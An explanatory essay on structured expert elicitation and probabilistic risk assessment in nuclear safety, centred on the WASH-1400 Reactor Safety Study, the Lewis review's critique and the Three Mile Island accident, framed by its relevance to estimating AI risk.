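# Expert elicitation as a way to estimate risk: the nuclear precedent and AI

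## Risk, probability and the use of expert judgement

Expert elicitation, also called structured expert judgement, is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from specialists. Engineers, regulators and scientists use it when they need a number for a decision but cannot get one from existing records, usually because the event is rare or the technology is new. Its best-known use is in nuclear safety, where it provides inputs to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an analysis that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and what harm it does. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, as the first full-scope PRA. Since 2025, researchers trying to quantify the harm that artificial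 intelligence (AI) might enable have cited the nuclear experience as a precedent.

### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) provides the definition of risk that nuclear analysts use. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list, and each entry gives a scenario $s_i$, its likelihood $p_i$ and a measure of its damage $x_i$. The risk is the set of all entries, $R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$.

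People often reduce risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick call misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death, but few people would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the whole list of scenarios, with the probability and consequence of each, or a curve drawn from it that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great.

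A list of scenarios can omit those that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of WASH-1400 who raises this problem, and they concede the point. They add an "other" category to the list and give it its own probability. Analysts set that probability from the available evidence, which always includes the fact that nothing in the "other" category has happened yet. That fact is stronger evidence when a technology has a long record than when it has a short one.

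*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the definition to events that AI causes or makes worse. But according to *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), the three-part definition is too vague to use in an analysis until someone decides what "likelihood" and "consequence" mean. Most analysts pick a probability and a single number for harm without explaining why. The choice matters a good deal, at least for likelihood.

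### Frequency, belief and two kinds of uncertainty

A frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, such as failures per thousand valve openings or accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). A degree of belief is how confident someone is, on the evidence they have, that a statement is true. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "probability" for degrees of belief, and they use frequencies to give it a scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, will produce number 632 or lower. Someone equally confident that a horse will win a race can give that the same probability, even though the race will run only once. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives a mission to Mars as another one-off case, where the analyst has no frequency to report and states a degree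 of confidence instead.

In reactor safety the two ideas usually appear together. Suppose a relief valve has failed to close on 2 of 100 openings. The best estimate of its failure frequency is 0.02, with a standard 90 percent interval from about 0.004 to 0.06. After 200 failures in 10,000 openings, the best estimate is still 0.02, but the interval has shrunk to roughly 0.018 to 0.022. The extra openings have reduced the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the frequency. Nobody can yet tell whether the valve will fail on the next opening, because that depends on chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, which more data of this kind will not remove. Kaplan preferred to state a likelihood as a frequency with a probability distribution over its possible values, which includes both kinds of uncertainty.

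### An accident sequence with numbers

An event tree follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. Take an invented reactor in which some disturbance raises the pressure 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average. A relief valve opens to let off steam and should then close again. It sticks open with probability 0.02, and coolant starts to escape. The operators should notice and shut a backup valve, and they fail to respond with probability 0.01. The tree has three ends:

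| Path | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes | 0.1 × 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Valve sticks open, operators respond | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.99 | 0.00198 |
| Valve sticks open, operators fail to respond | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.00002 |

The estimated frequency of the accident is 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 reactor-years. No single reactor will run long enough to check that figure, so analysts calculate it from its parts. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The 0.01 must be the chance that the operators fail given that the valve has stuck, amid any alarms and confusing readings this causes. A figure from calm training sessions would probably be too low.

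A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to its causes. Nuclear engineers adopted the technique in the 1960s from aerospace, where, as Bartel recounts, the Minuteman missile programme had used it. Branches meet at OR gates, where any one cause is enough, or at AND gates, where all the causes must occur. Suppose the valve sticks if its mechanism jams (probability 0.015) or its closing signal fails (0.005), for a total of about 0.02. The signal fails only if two separate channels both fail. If each channel has a 0.07 probability of failing, the probability that both fail is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005.

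This last step assumes that the channels fail independently. A single event that disables both, such as a flooded cabinet, is called a common-cause failure. If such an event has probability 0.01, the signal fails about three times as often, the valve sticks with a probability of about 0.03, and the accident frequency rises by half.

Of the three main inputs, the frequency of the initiating event could certainly come from records. A hundred similar reactors would see about ten such disturbances a year, so a few years of reports would establish the rate. Records are less certain to supply the valve's failure rate. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) recommends that analysts look first at event reports, earlier research, manufacturers' data, operating histories and tests, and consult experts only if these don't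 settle the failure rate. Even good test data may come from milder conditions than those of an accident, and then somebody has to judge how far the data apply.

Operator error is the hard part of estimating a plant's risk. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) acknowledges that practically no direct data exist on the probability of human error in plant events, because no two events have the same context. A probability such as 0.01 for operator error therefore requires judgement.

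### How an elicitation runs

The NRC prefers data wherever it is possible to collect them, and it warns against choosing elicitation to save money. A proper elicitation is slow and expensive.

The NRC considers getting every expert to understand the question in the same way to be probably the biggest challenge in expert elicitation. In one of its projects, on human error, the organisers asked how likely condition X was to lead to consequence Y, but several experts thought they were being asked how often X happens. The organisers cleared up the confusion at the start of the first workshop and kept repeating the point, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the project lead left out that expert's figures. In another project, the experts and the sponsor turned out to have several different ideas of what a common-cause failure was, which nobody had thought to check because the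 term is so familiar in the field.

The organisers then look for experts who know the subject, together cover the range of opinion in it, and have no stake in the answer. In the NRC's pilot projects, workshops became hard to manage with more than six or seven experts giving judgements. Boring and colleagues, who wrote for analysts on a tighter schedule, accept two or three.

Training should start before the experts see the collected data, so that they do not fix on a number at first reading. Much of the training concerns probability. Many engineers are used to working out what will happen under given conditions and are uneasy with degrees of belief, especially very small ones. One participant in the human-error project said of their own figures, "I had no idea what they actually meant". After a session on very low probabilities, the same panel gave more consistent estimates.

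Each expert then gives a distribution, commonly as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the 5th percentile, a 5 percent chance that it lies above the 95th, and an equal chance that it lies on either side of the 50th, the median. The order of the questions matters, so the interviewer starts with the extremes. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value turned out to be 10 or 15 percent beyond the stated bound, and to explain how that could have happened. If the expert can think of a plausible explanation, the bound moves outwards. The middle values come last. The expert also writes down the reasons for each number, including the data and assumptions behind it.

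An expert might give 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05 for the operators in the invented reactor. With the other two inputs held fixed, the accident frequency ranges from 0.000004 to 0.0001 a year, a factor of 25 that comes entirely from the one judged input.

The experts then present their figures to one another and defend them. They may revise them afterwards, with their reasons recorded, but the facilitator does not push for agreement. The NRC's stated aim is to represent the spread of views in the technical community, which is a weaker aim than finding the truth because a whole field can be wrong.

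Most uses need a single distribution, so the organisers combine the individual ones, either by a mathematical rule (pooling) or through further discussion. The final report names the experts and records each one's answer, including outliers. It also sets out the data, the method of combination and the panel's opinion on how long the result will stay valid. *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion* (Meyer and Booker, 1990) counts this record among the main advantages of formal methods over off-the-cuff opinion, because outsiders can scrutinise it and update the result when new information arrives.

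### Where judgement goes wrong

The structure also guards against some well-documented errors. The most troublesome for risk work is overconfidence, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. The NRC reports that when people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, it does so only 30 to 60 percent of the time. That result concerns people in general, but Meyer and Booker describe the same error among experts answering an engineering question, who tend to estimate only a quarter to a half of the real variation in the temperature at which a component overheats.

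Anchoring means starting from a number or case already in mind and adjusting too little. In the human-error project, the panel started each estimate from whatever examples they happened to recall from their own experience and worked outwards. The NRC considers this unavoidable when data are scarce. Asking experts for extremes first is meant to reduce anchoring, though only partly.

Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely because instances of it come easily to mind. An engineer who was on shift when a pipe burst will tend to overestimate how often pipes burst. The bias can also lead people to underestimate the risk of rare accidents, since most of these have not happened recently.

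Warning experts about these biases seems to have little effect, as NRC staff observed in several of their own projects. Practice with feedback works better, but Meyer and Booker point out that the feedback has to be immediate, frequent and specific to the task. Weather forecasters get that kind of feedback, while someone who estimates the frequency of a reactor accident may never learn the answer. However, analysts can score experts on other questions from their field if the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them.

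### Surveys, tournaments and markets

An opinion survey collects many people's views, usually once and without giving them a common body of evidence, and reports how the answers divide. If 20 percent of respondents expect a disaster, that does not mean the disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening. The NRC quotes a 1996 warning that the fraction of experts who hold a view "is not proportional to the probability of that view being correct". In an elicitation, each expert gives a probability and then the reasons for it.

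In a forecasting tournament, participants answer questions that will resolve by a set date, and the organisers then score their forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Both methods test forecasts against actual outcomes, a check that elicitation often lacks. This check is of little use for very rare events. A contract on an accident at one reactor next year would almost certainly expire worthless whether the true frequency was 0.00002 or ten times that. A market price also comes without reasons, which are a large part of what the sponsor of an elicitation pays for. The methods overlap, since some surveys ask for full distributions and some tournaments collect written arguments.

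How much we can learn about elicited estimates of AI risk from half a century of nuclear experience depends on how accurate the reactor estimates were, and on whether a method developed for machinery with failure records still works when the harm involves people who adapt and a technology that changes within months.

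## How WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt

By 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had an official estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be but no usable estimate of how likely one was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) begins with WASH-740, a 1957 report in which Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and arrived at roughly one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

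### Why the AEC wanted a number

In the mid-1960s, two attempts to improve on the poll produced estimates that AEC staff decided were useless. A contractor with few operating records to work from concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based on both judgement and failure data, was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ per reactor-year. The highest and lowest figures across the two estimates differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The agency published neither the estimates nor the new consequence figures, which ran to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

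Until 1966, AEC reviewers had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the core. That year they realised that in the large reactors then on order, a molten core might get through the reactor vessel and breach the building. The case for safety then depended on a core melt (the overheating and melting of the reactor's fuel) being very improbable, and manufacturers offered correspondingly low estimates. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

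Meanwhile a senator was asking for the unpublished update, and in 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental statements. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than the AEC's own judgement as evidence that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider. Some AEC officials hoped that a probabilistic study would answer these demands by showing the public that reactors were safe. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's blog, attributes much of the trouble that followed to that promotional motive.

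In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct the study. Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine, an AEC staff member, ran the project day to day. Levine cared more about giving regulators a new tool than about public relations. According to the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the study involved 60 people, took three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory duties in January 1975 and published the final report that October.

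Hanauer had wondered whether the AEC should start such a study before it knew how to do one. In May 1973, when little of the fault-tree work was done, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. That was about what they expected, and they let him go on. His team's draft, published in August 1974, gave one in 17,000 as the overall probability of an accident. The two figures are for slightly different events, since a core can melt without much harm outside the plant, but Wellock reports that the results surprised even Rasmussen.

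### Two plants and their trees

Operating records were of little direct help. US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above roughly 1 in 70 per reactor-year, but it is too short to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

The team therefore built trees for two plants. Surry, in Virginia, has pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling, and Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, has boiling-water reactors. The team used these two plants to represent the 100 or so it expected to be operating by about 1980. It used weather and population data to allow for differences between sites, but added no uncertainty for differences between the reactors.

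In 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study, and the panel found many faults, including that omission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out that the boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps. The trip cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10, but many other reactors had no such device in 1975.

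The event trees started from two kinds of event. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break lets water out of the cooling system and the emergency system has to replace it. In a transient, a disturbance requires the reactor to shut down, and other systems must remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. WASH-1400 used a fault tree for each safety system to estimate the chance that it would fail, then added the frequencies of all the sequences that ended in a melted core to get the total frequency of core melts.

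A real plant has perhaps billions of such paths, so the analysts had to use judgement to pick out the few that seemed to matter before they estimated any probabilities. Trees also reduce each event to yes or no, even when it comes in degrees. A valve can leak without failing completely, and a fire can last minutes or hours.

### Records, ranges and opinions

The team estimated the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components from reactor records where it could. These were too sparse for many rare faults, so it added records of similar components from outside the nuclear industry, and engineers had to judge how far those applied to a reactor accident. Lewis and colleagues thought the wider data were an improvement and the best anyone could have done. But they found cases where the team had derived a whole distribution from a few data points, and the distribution for pipe failures covered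 several orders of magnitude.

Where the team had no records, it relied on the opinion of engineers who knew that type of event. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, describe WASH-1400 as the first study to use expert judgement extensively to fill gaps in the data. They date the first attempt at a structured procedure for the whole process to a later NRC study, published in 1990. The engineers who supplied figures for WASH-1400 therefore probably did so without most of the safeguards that the NRC now recommends. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the team had not properly labelled which numbers were measurements, which came from a model and which were somebody's opinion.

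The team described nearly every input with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in factors, so the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. If engineers give a pump a median failure probability of 0.001, with a 90 percent range from 0.0001 to 0.01, the mean of the lognormal curve is about 0.0027, because the high values pull the average up. The team reported medians, but some readers mistook them for means and so thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. Some of the data did not look at all lognormal, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that fitting the curve to data had put any estimate off by more than a factor of two or three.

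Human error was harder to estimate. Plant staff can start an accident, disable a safety system during maintenance, or make things worse while trying to follow emergency procedures, but they can also save the plant. The evidence on all of this was weak, and much of it came from non-nuclear work. Where it was too weak, the team apparently used expert opinion to decide how much human error contributed to an accident sequence. Timing was also hard to model, because an operator's action may help only within a short period and event trees do not easily represent time.

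Lewis's panel had no expert on human error. The specialists it consulted thought the human-error estimates were well done in the circumstances, though nobody had reviewed them in depth. The panel suspected that the team had given operators too little credit for rescuing plants, and thought it might have missed some accident sequences in which a human mistake has serious results.

The final report put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For 100 reactors, the central figure implies one core melt every 200 years on average, and the ends of the range imply one every 1,000 years and one every 40 years.

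As Lewis and colleagues stressed, engineers gave subjective probabilities for some of the individual steps, and WASH-1400 calculated the total of 1 in 20,000 from the steps. No expert had proposed that figure. The AEC's 1957 poll had instead asked people about a whole accident, which none of them had ever seen.

The breakdown of the total was at least as informative as the total. Designers had concentrated on a sudden large break in the cooling system, but the trees gave more weight to small leaks, transients and human error. In the pressurised-water reactor, the largest single contributor was a problem with a check valve. That finding was useful whether or not anyone believed the 1 in 20,000 estimate, and the industry had dealt with the problem by the time the panel reported.

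### Three control rods

The team used a "square-root bounding model" to allow for common-cause failures, and this caused more uproar than any other part of the statistics. Lewis and colleagues illustrated the model with the control rods of the boiling-water reactor, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The WASH-1400 team wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail.

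A single rod fails with probability 0.0001. If the three fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is

$$(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}.$$

The team took this as its lower bound. For the upper bound it assumed that in 1 percent of the cases where one rod fails, the same cause disables the others:

$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}.$$

It then took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds:

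$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}.$$

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 500 times higher.

The geometric mean is the right midpoint if the uncertainty is lognormal and the two bounds lie symmetrically on either side of the centre. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe that either condition held, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They called the lower bound "so low as to be absurd" and saw no sense in which the upper bound was its mirror image.

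If the analysts had chosen a lower bound 100 times lower, the geometric mean would have fallen by a factor of 10, while the ordinary average would hardly have changed. A less realistic optimistic model would therefore have made the reactor appear safer. The lognormal assumption does not justify the low figure either. If the two bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal curve, its median is $10^{-9}$, but its mean is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$, which is higher than the upper bound.

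The panel had no quarrel with the principle from which the team started. An analyst who is unsure which model is right can weight each one by the probability that it is correct:

$$P = \sum_M P(M)\,Q(M).$$

Here $P(M)$ is the failure probability according to model $M$, and $Q(M)$ is the experts' confidence in that model. The models must cover every possibility without overlapping. If the two control-rod models were the only candidates, an answer of $10^{-9}$ would require 99.9 percent confidence that the rods fail independently. An expert who gave the common-cause model a 10 percent chance would get $10^{-7}$. Using the formula for combining the bounds was therefore equivalent to assuming 99.9 percent confidence, which no expert had stated. It is hard to believe that anyone on the project would have claimed to be that sure if asked directly.

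NRC staff later used records to estimate the chance that the whole shutdown system would fail. A test at a US-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable, and the staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action when needed is $0.0015 \times 2/52$, or about 0.00006. That is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. The calculation is based on an observed failure, though a single failure leaves a lot of room for error.

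A discrepancy of a factor of four or five is also much smaller than 500, so the control-rod example does not show how wrong the whole study was. Lewis and colleagues thought the square-root model drew so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined. In most of the other disputes, each side could only assert that the other was wrong. For cases like this, they advised analysts to state an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, keep the bounds narrow enough to be useful, and carry them through to the end of the calculation.

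### The verdict of the Lewis review

The NRC chose critics and defenders of the study for the panel, along with people who had taken no part in the argument. After a year's work, the members agreed that the method was sound. They argued that event trees and fault trees are an application of logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. They urged the NRC to use the trees more, especially to decide which safety problems deserved research and inspection.

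Lewis and colleagues also defended subjective probabilities, which some critics had dismissed as mere opinion. The WASH-1400 team could not have reached a numerical conclusion without them. Some opinions are accurate, and the panel gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. The comparison is generous, because people who set odds see the result of every race, while engineers get no such feedback on something that has never happened. The panel made an exception for such cases, giving the rupture of a nuclear pressure vessel as an example. With no experience to draw on, an expert could be badly wrong, so the panel wanted analysts to identify these figures clearly and to treat any result that depended on them with extra caution.

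The panel was harsher about probability models that ignored what was known. In March 1975, a few months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems at once. The last four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they worked by compressed air, which had run out after frequent use. WASH-1400 estimated how likely the valves had been to fail sooner, when the core was hotter and losing water faster. It assumed that they failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. The panel noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

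The panel's most quoted finding is that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It judged the factor of 5 too small but said it could not work out the right one in the time available. Part of the reason was that the team had carried only some of the uncertainties through the calculation. It left out the uncertainty in the control-rod estimate, for example, because the square-root formula had turned a range of a million into a single number. A study for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, concluded instead that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1981).

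Expert opinion contributed to false precision in the estimates of health effects. The team had put the dose of radiation that kills half of those exposed, given good supportive treatment, at 510 rads. Lewis's panel found the figure reasonable but heard values from 400 to 600. Using 400 would double the estimated number of early deaths, and using 600 would halve it. For cancers, the panel thought that an upper limit about five times the team's figure, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among specialists. It concluded that the specialists advising the team had held too narrow a range of views, so their stated uncertainty was also too narrow. More careful arithmetic could not correct this because the problem was in the choice of experts.

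Even with wide error bounds, the estimate of 1 in 20,000 could have been about right, but the panel could not tell whether it was too high or too low. Some features of the study made the estimate too high. For example, it used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and gave no credit for resourceful operators, although the staff at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor, partly by improvising. Other features made it too low, above all the treatment of failures with a common cause and the chance that the analysts had missed something important. The panel was also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Its members could find no way to weigh the two groups of errors against each other.

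The panel members disagreed about how much the missing sequences might matter. Some inferred that undiscovered sequences could raise the total risk by a small multiple at most, because nobody since 1975 had found one that would double or triple the estimate. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. At the time, that limit came from several hundred reactor-years without a melt, and the WASH-1400 figure was less than 100 times lower. If von Hippel was right, engineers could still use the trees to find a plant's weaknesses, but the total gave the public little more reassurance than the operating record.

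The panel members were all irritated by how the report was put together. It was nearly a foot thick, its pages did not run in a single sequence, and about thirty of them appeared twice. The panel called it "inscrutable". This was a technical criticism as well as a stylistic one, because reviewers cannot check a calculation they cannot follow, and the panel regarded peer review as the only real assurance of quality for such work.

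Far more people read the executive summary, which Lewis's panel considered misleading because it did not show the full consequences of an accident or how uncertain the probabilities were. The summary put a person's chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors at one in 5 billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. Its graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers, and the uncertainty factors of 5 appeared in notes underneath. The main report, however, calculated long-term harm more systematically than anyone had before.

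In January 1979 the Commission issued a policy statement that accepted many of the panel's criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. According to the NRC history, the commissioners also told their staff to be cautious in using probabilistic risk assessment. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen find people for the study and later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". This effect lasted about two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island.

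## Whether WASH-1400's estimates proved right

A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, three and a half years after the final WASH-1400 report. An early draft of an essay on AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon said the study had correctly predicted details of the accident that earlier experts had missed. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the claim and found the case of little relevance to AI. The final essay left the passage out, partly because Muehlhauser and Salamon had not had time to check it themselves.

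Calling WASH-1400 "predictive" could mean that it ranked the contributors to risk correctly, described the accident that later happened, estimated the frequency of core melts correctly, or used failure rates with uncertainty ranges of about the right width. The evidence is strongest for the ranking and weakest for the frequency.

### What the team ranked highest

The main volume, which the NRC published in October 1975, groups the pressurised-water reactor's core melts by what starts the accident. All figures are medians.

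| Start of the accident | Occurrences per reactor-year | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break wider than 6 inches | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Break of 2 to 6 inches | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Leak of ½ to 2 inches | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Transient, then loss of cooling | about 10 transients of all kinds | about $10^{-5}$ |
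| Rupture of the reactor vessel | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The smallest leaks cause about seven times as many melts as the large breaks. They happen ten times as often, and the high-pressure pumps that have to cope with them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps that cope with a large break. Human error accounts for a good part of the total. Some time after a leak starts, operators have to realign valves so that the emergency system can recirculate water, and the chance of failure at that stage depended largely on whether they did it properly. (The check-valve fault was responsible for most of the large releases of radioactivity from this reactor, but only a small share of its melts.)

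In the boiling-water reactor, transients accounted for nearly all of the estimated core-melt frequency. About ten shutdowns a year, each with a 1.6 in a million chance that the heat-removal systems would then fail, gave roughly $2 \times 10^{-5}$ melts per reactor-year. Failure to shut down added another $10^{-5}$, and leaks added less than $10^{-6}$.

In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its research or regulatory priorities enough to reflect WASH-1400's findings on transients, small leaks and human error. The Three Mile Island accident six months later involved all three.

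### Three Mile Island, step by step

The accident began as a transient when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The control rods dropped seconds later and stopped the chain reaction. The pressure then fell, but the valve stuck open, so the plant had a small leak.

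Backup feedwater pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their lines closed, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. Meanwhile the emergency pumps began to inject water into the reactor, as they should. A light in the control room showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed that it had closed. They judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Water was escaping through the open relief valve at the top of this tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing coolant. Judging by the standard readings, the system appeared to be overfilling (EPRI Journal, 1980). The operators, who had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, cut back the emergency injection. The leak continued for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve,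 and about half the core melted.

In outline, the Three Mile Island accident was a transient that became a small leak, followed by the loss of emergency injection. WASH-1400 had found a small leak with failed injection to be the most likely single route to a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor, at about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ per reactor-year. However, it attributed the failure of injection mainly to faulty equipment, whereas at Three Mile Island operators turned down equipment that was working.

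Analysts call this an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than a failure to take a required one. Required actions are fairly easy to list from a plant's procedures, but a confused operator might do almost anything. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo from the NRC's head of research, concluded that PRA could readily have predicted which functions and systems would fail at Three Mile Island, but that it did not model well how the accident unfolded through the operators' mistake. WASH-1400 therefore described this type of accident and ranked it high, but nobody could have used its trees to predict the specific sequence of events.

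WASH-1400 had also not analysed the damaged reactor's design. Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor, and its steam generators held much less water than Surry's and could boil dry within minutes of losing their supply. The match may mean that the ranking applied beyond the two plants studied, or it may have been partly luck. Either way, it gives no reason to think that the frequency calculated for Surry applied to a plant that left its operators less time to respond.

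WASH-1400 was too pessimistic about what would happen after a core melted. It assumed that the containment would sooner or later fail, but at Three Mile Island the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and little radioactivity escaped. WASH-1400 did, however, expect the most likely core melt to cause less than one death, which is consistent with that accident.

The accident restored the study's reputation, though this didn't depend on the figure of 1 in 20,000 being right. According to the NRC history, the commissions set up after the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the agency's chairman considered PRA important to licensing and inspection.

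### One melt in about 500 reactor-years

The LessWrong post's figure of 500 reactor-years of US experience at the time of the accident is roughly right. The WASH-1400 team counted about 200 by 1975, and some 60 reactors running for the next three and a half years would bring the total to just over 400.

If melts occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per reactor-year, the expected number in $T$ reactor-years is $\lambda T$, and the chance of exactly one is

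$$P(1) = \lambda T\, e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Over $T = 500$ reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 20,000 gives an expected 0.025 core melts and a 2.4 percent chance of exactly one. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of exactly one is 30 percent, about 12 times higher. With 430 reactor-years the ratio is 13, so the exact number of reactor-years hardly matters. Someone who had thought the WASH-1400 rate ten times as credible as 1 in 1,000 should have found the two rates about equally credible after the accident.

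The top of the study's range fits the accident better than its central estimate does. At 1 in 4,000, the chance of exactly one melt is 11 percent, more than a third of the chance at 1 in 1,000. The accident therefore counts against the central estimate, but a reader who had taken the range seriously, or had widened it as Lewis's panel advised, had no great reason to be surprised.

This calculation also rests on a single event, and was made because that event had happened. Dividing one accident by 500 reactor-years on the day after the accident gives too high a rate, because the count stops at the accident. With around 100 reactors running for most of the time since, American plants have now accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years without a second core melt. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is nearly six times as likely at a rate of 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 1,000, although 1 in 4,000 fits better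 than either. But regulators and operators changed the plants a great deal after 1979, so the later years do not really test an estimate made for the plants of 1975.

An early attempt at such a test, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, compared the study with the records of US reactors, light-water reactors worldwide, and the latter combined with the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the median was too low by at most a factor of 4, which would put the true rate at no more than 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. That was a strong claim for 1981, because ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt, and the world's power reactors did not accumulate that much experience until around 2011. The bound probably rests on a weaker standard of confidence. The damage at Three Mile Island was also still in doubt, since clean-up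 crews found out how much of the core had melted only later in the 1980s.

### Counting near misses

A short record provides more evidence if analysts also count accident precursors, which are events that completed part of an accident sequence without the final harm. Lewis's panel had recommended that the NRC apply WASH-1400's methods to these precursors. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979.

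Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. For each precursor, they drew an event tree and estimated how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong.

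Suppose a monthly test shows that a plant's backup feedwater pumps do not work. On average the fault has been there for two weeks, or 0.04 of a year. If the plant loses its main feedwater once a year, and its remaining means of cooling would fail one time in 20, the chance that the fault would have ended in core damage is

$$0.04 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 0.002.$$

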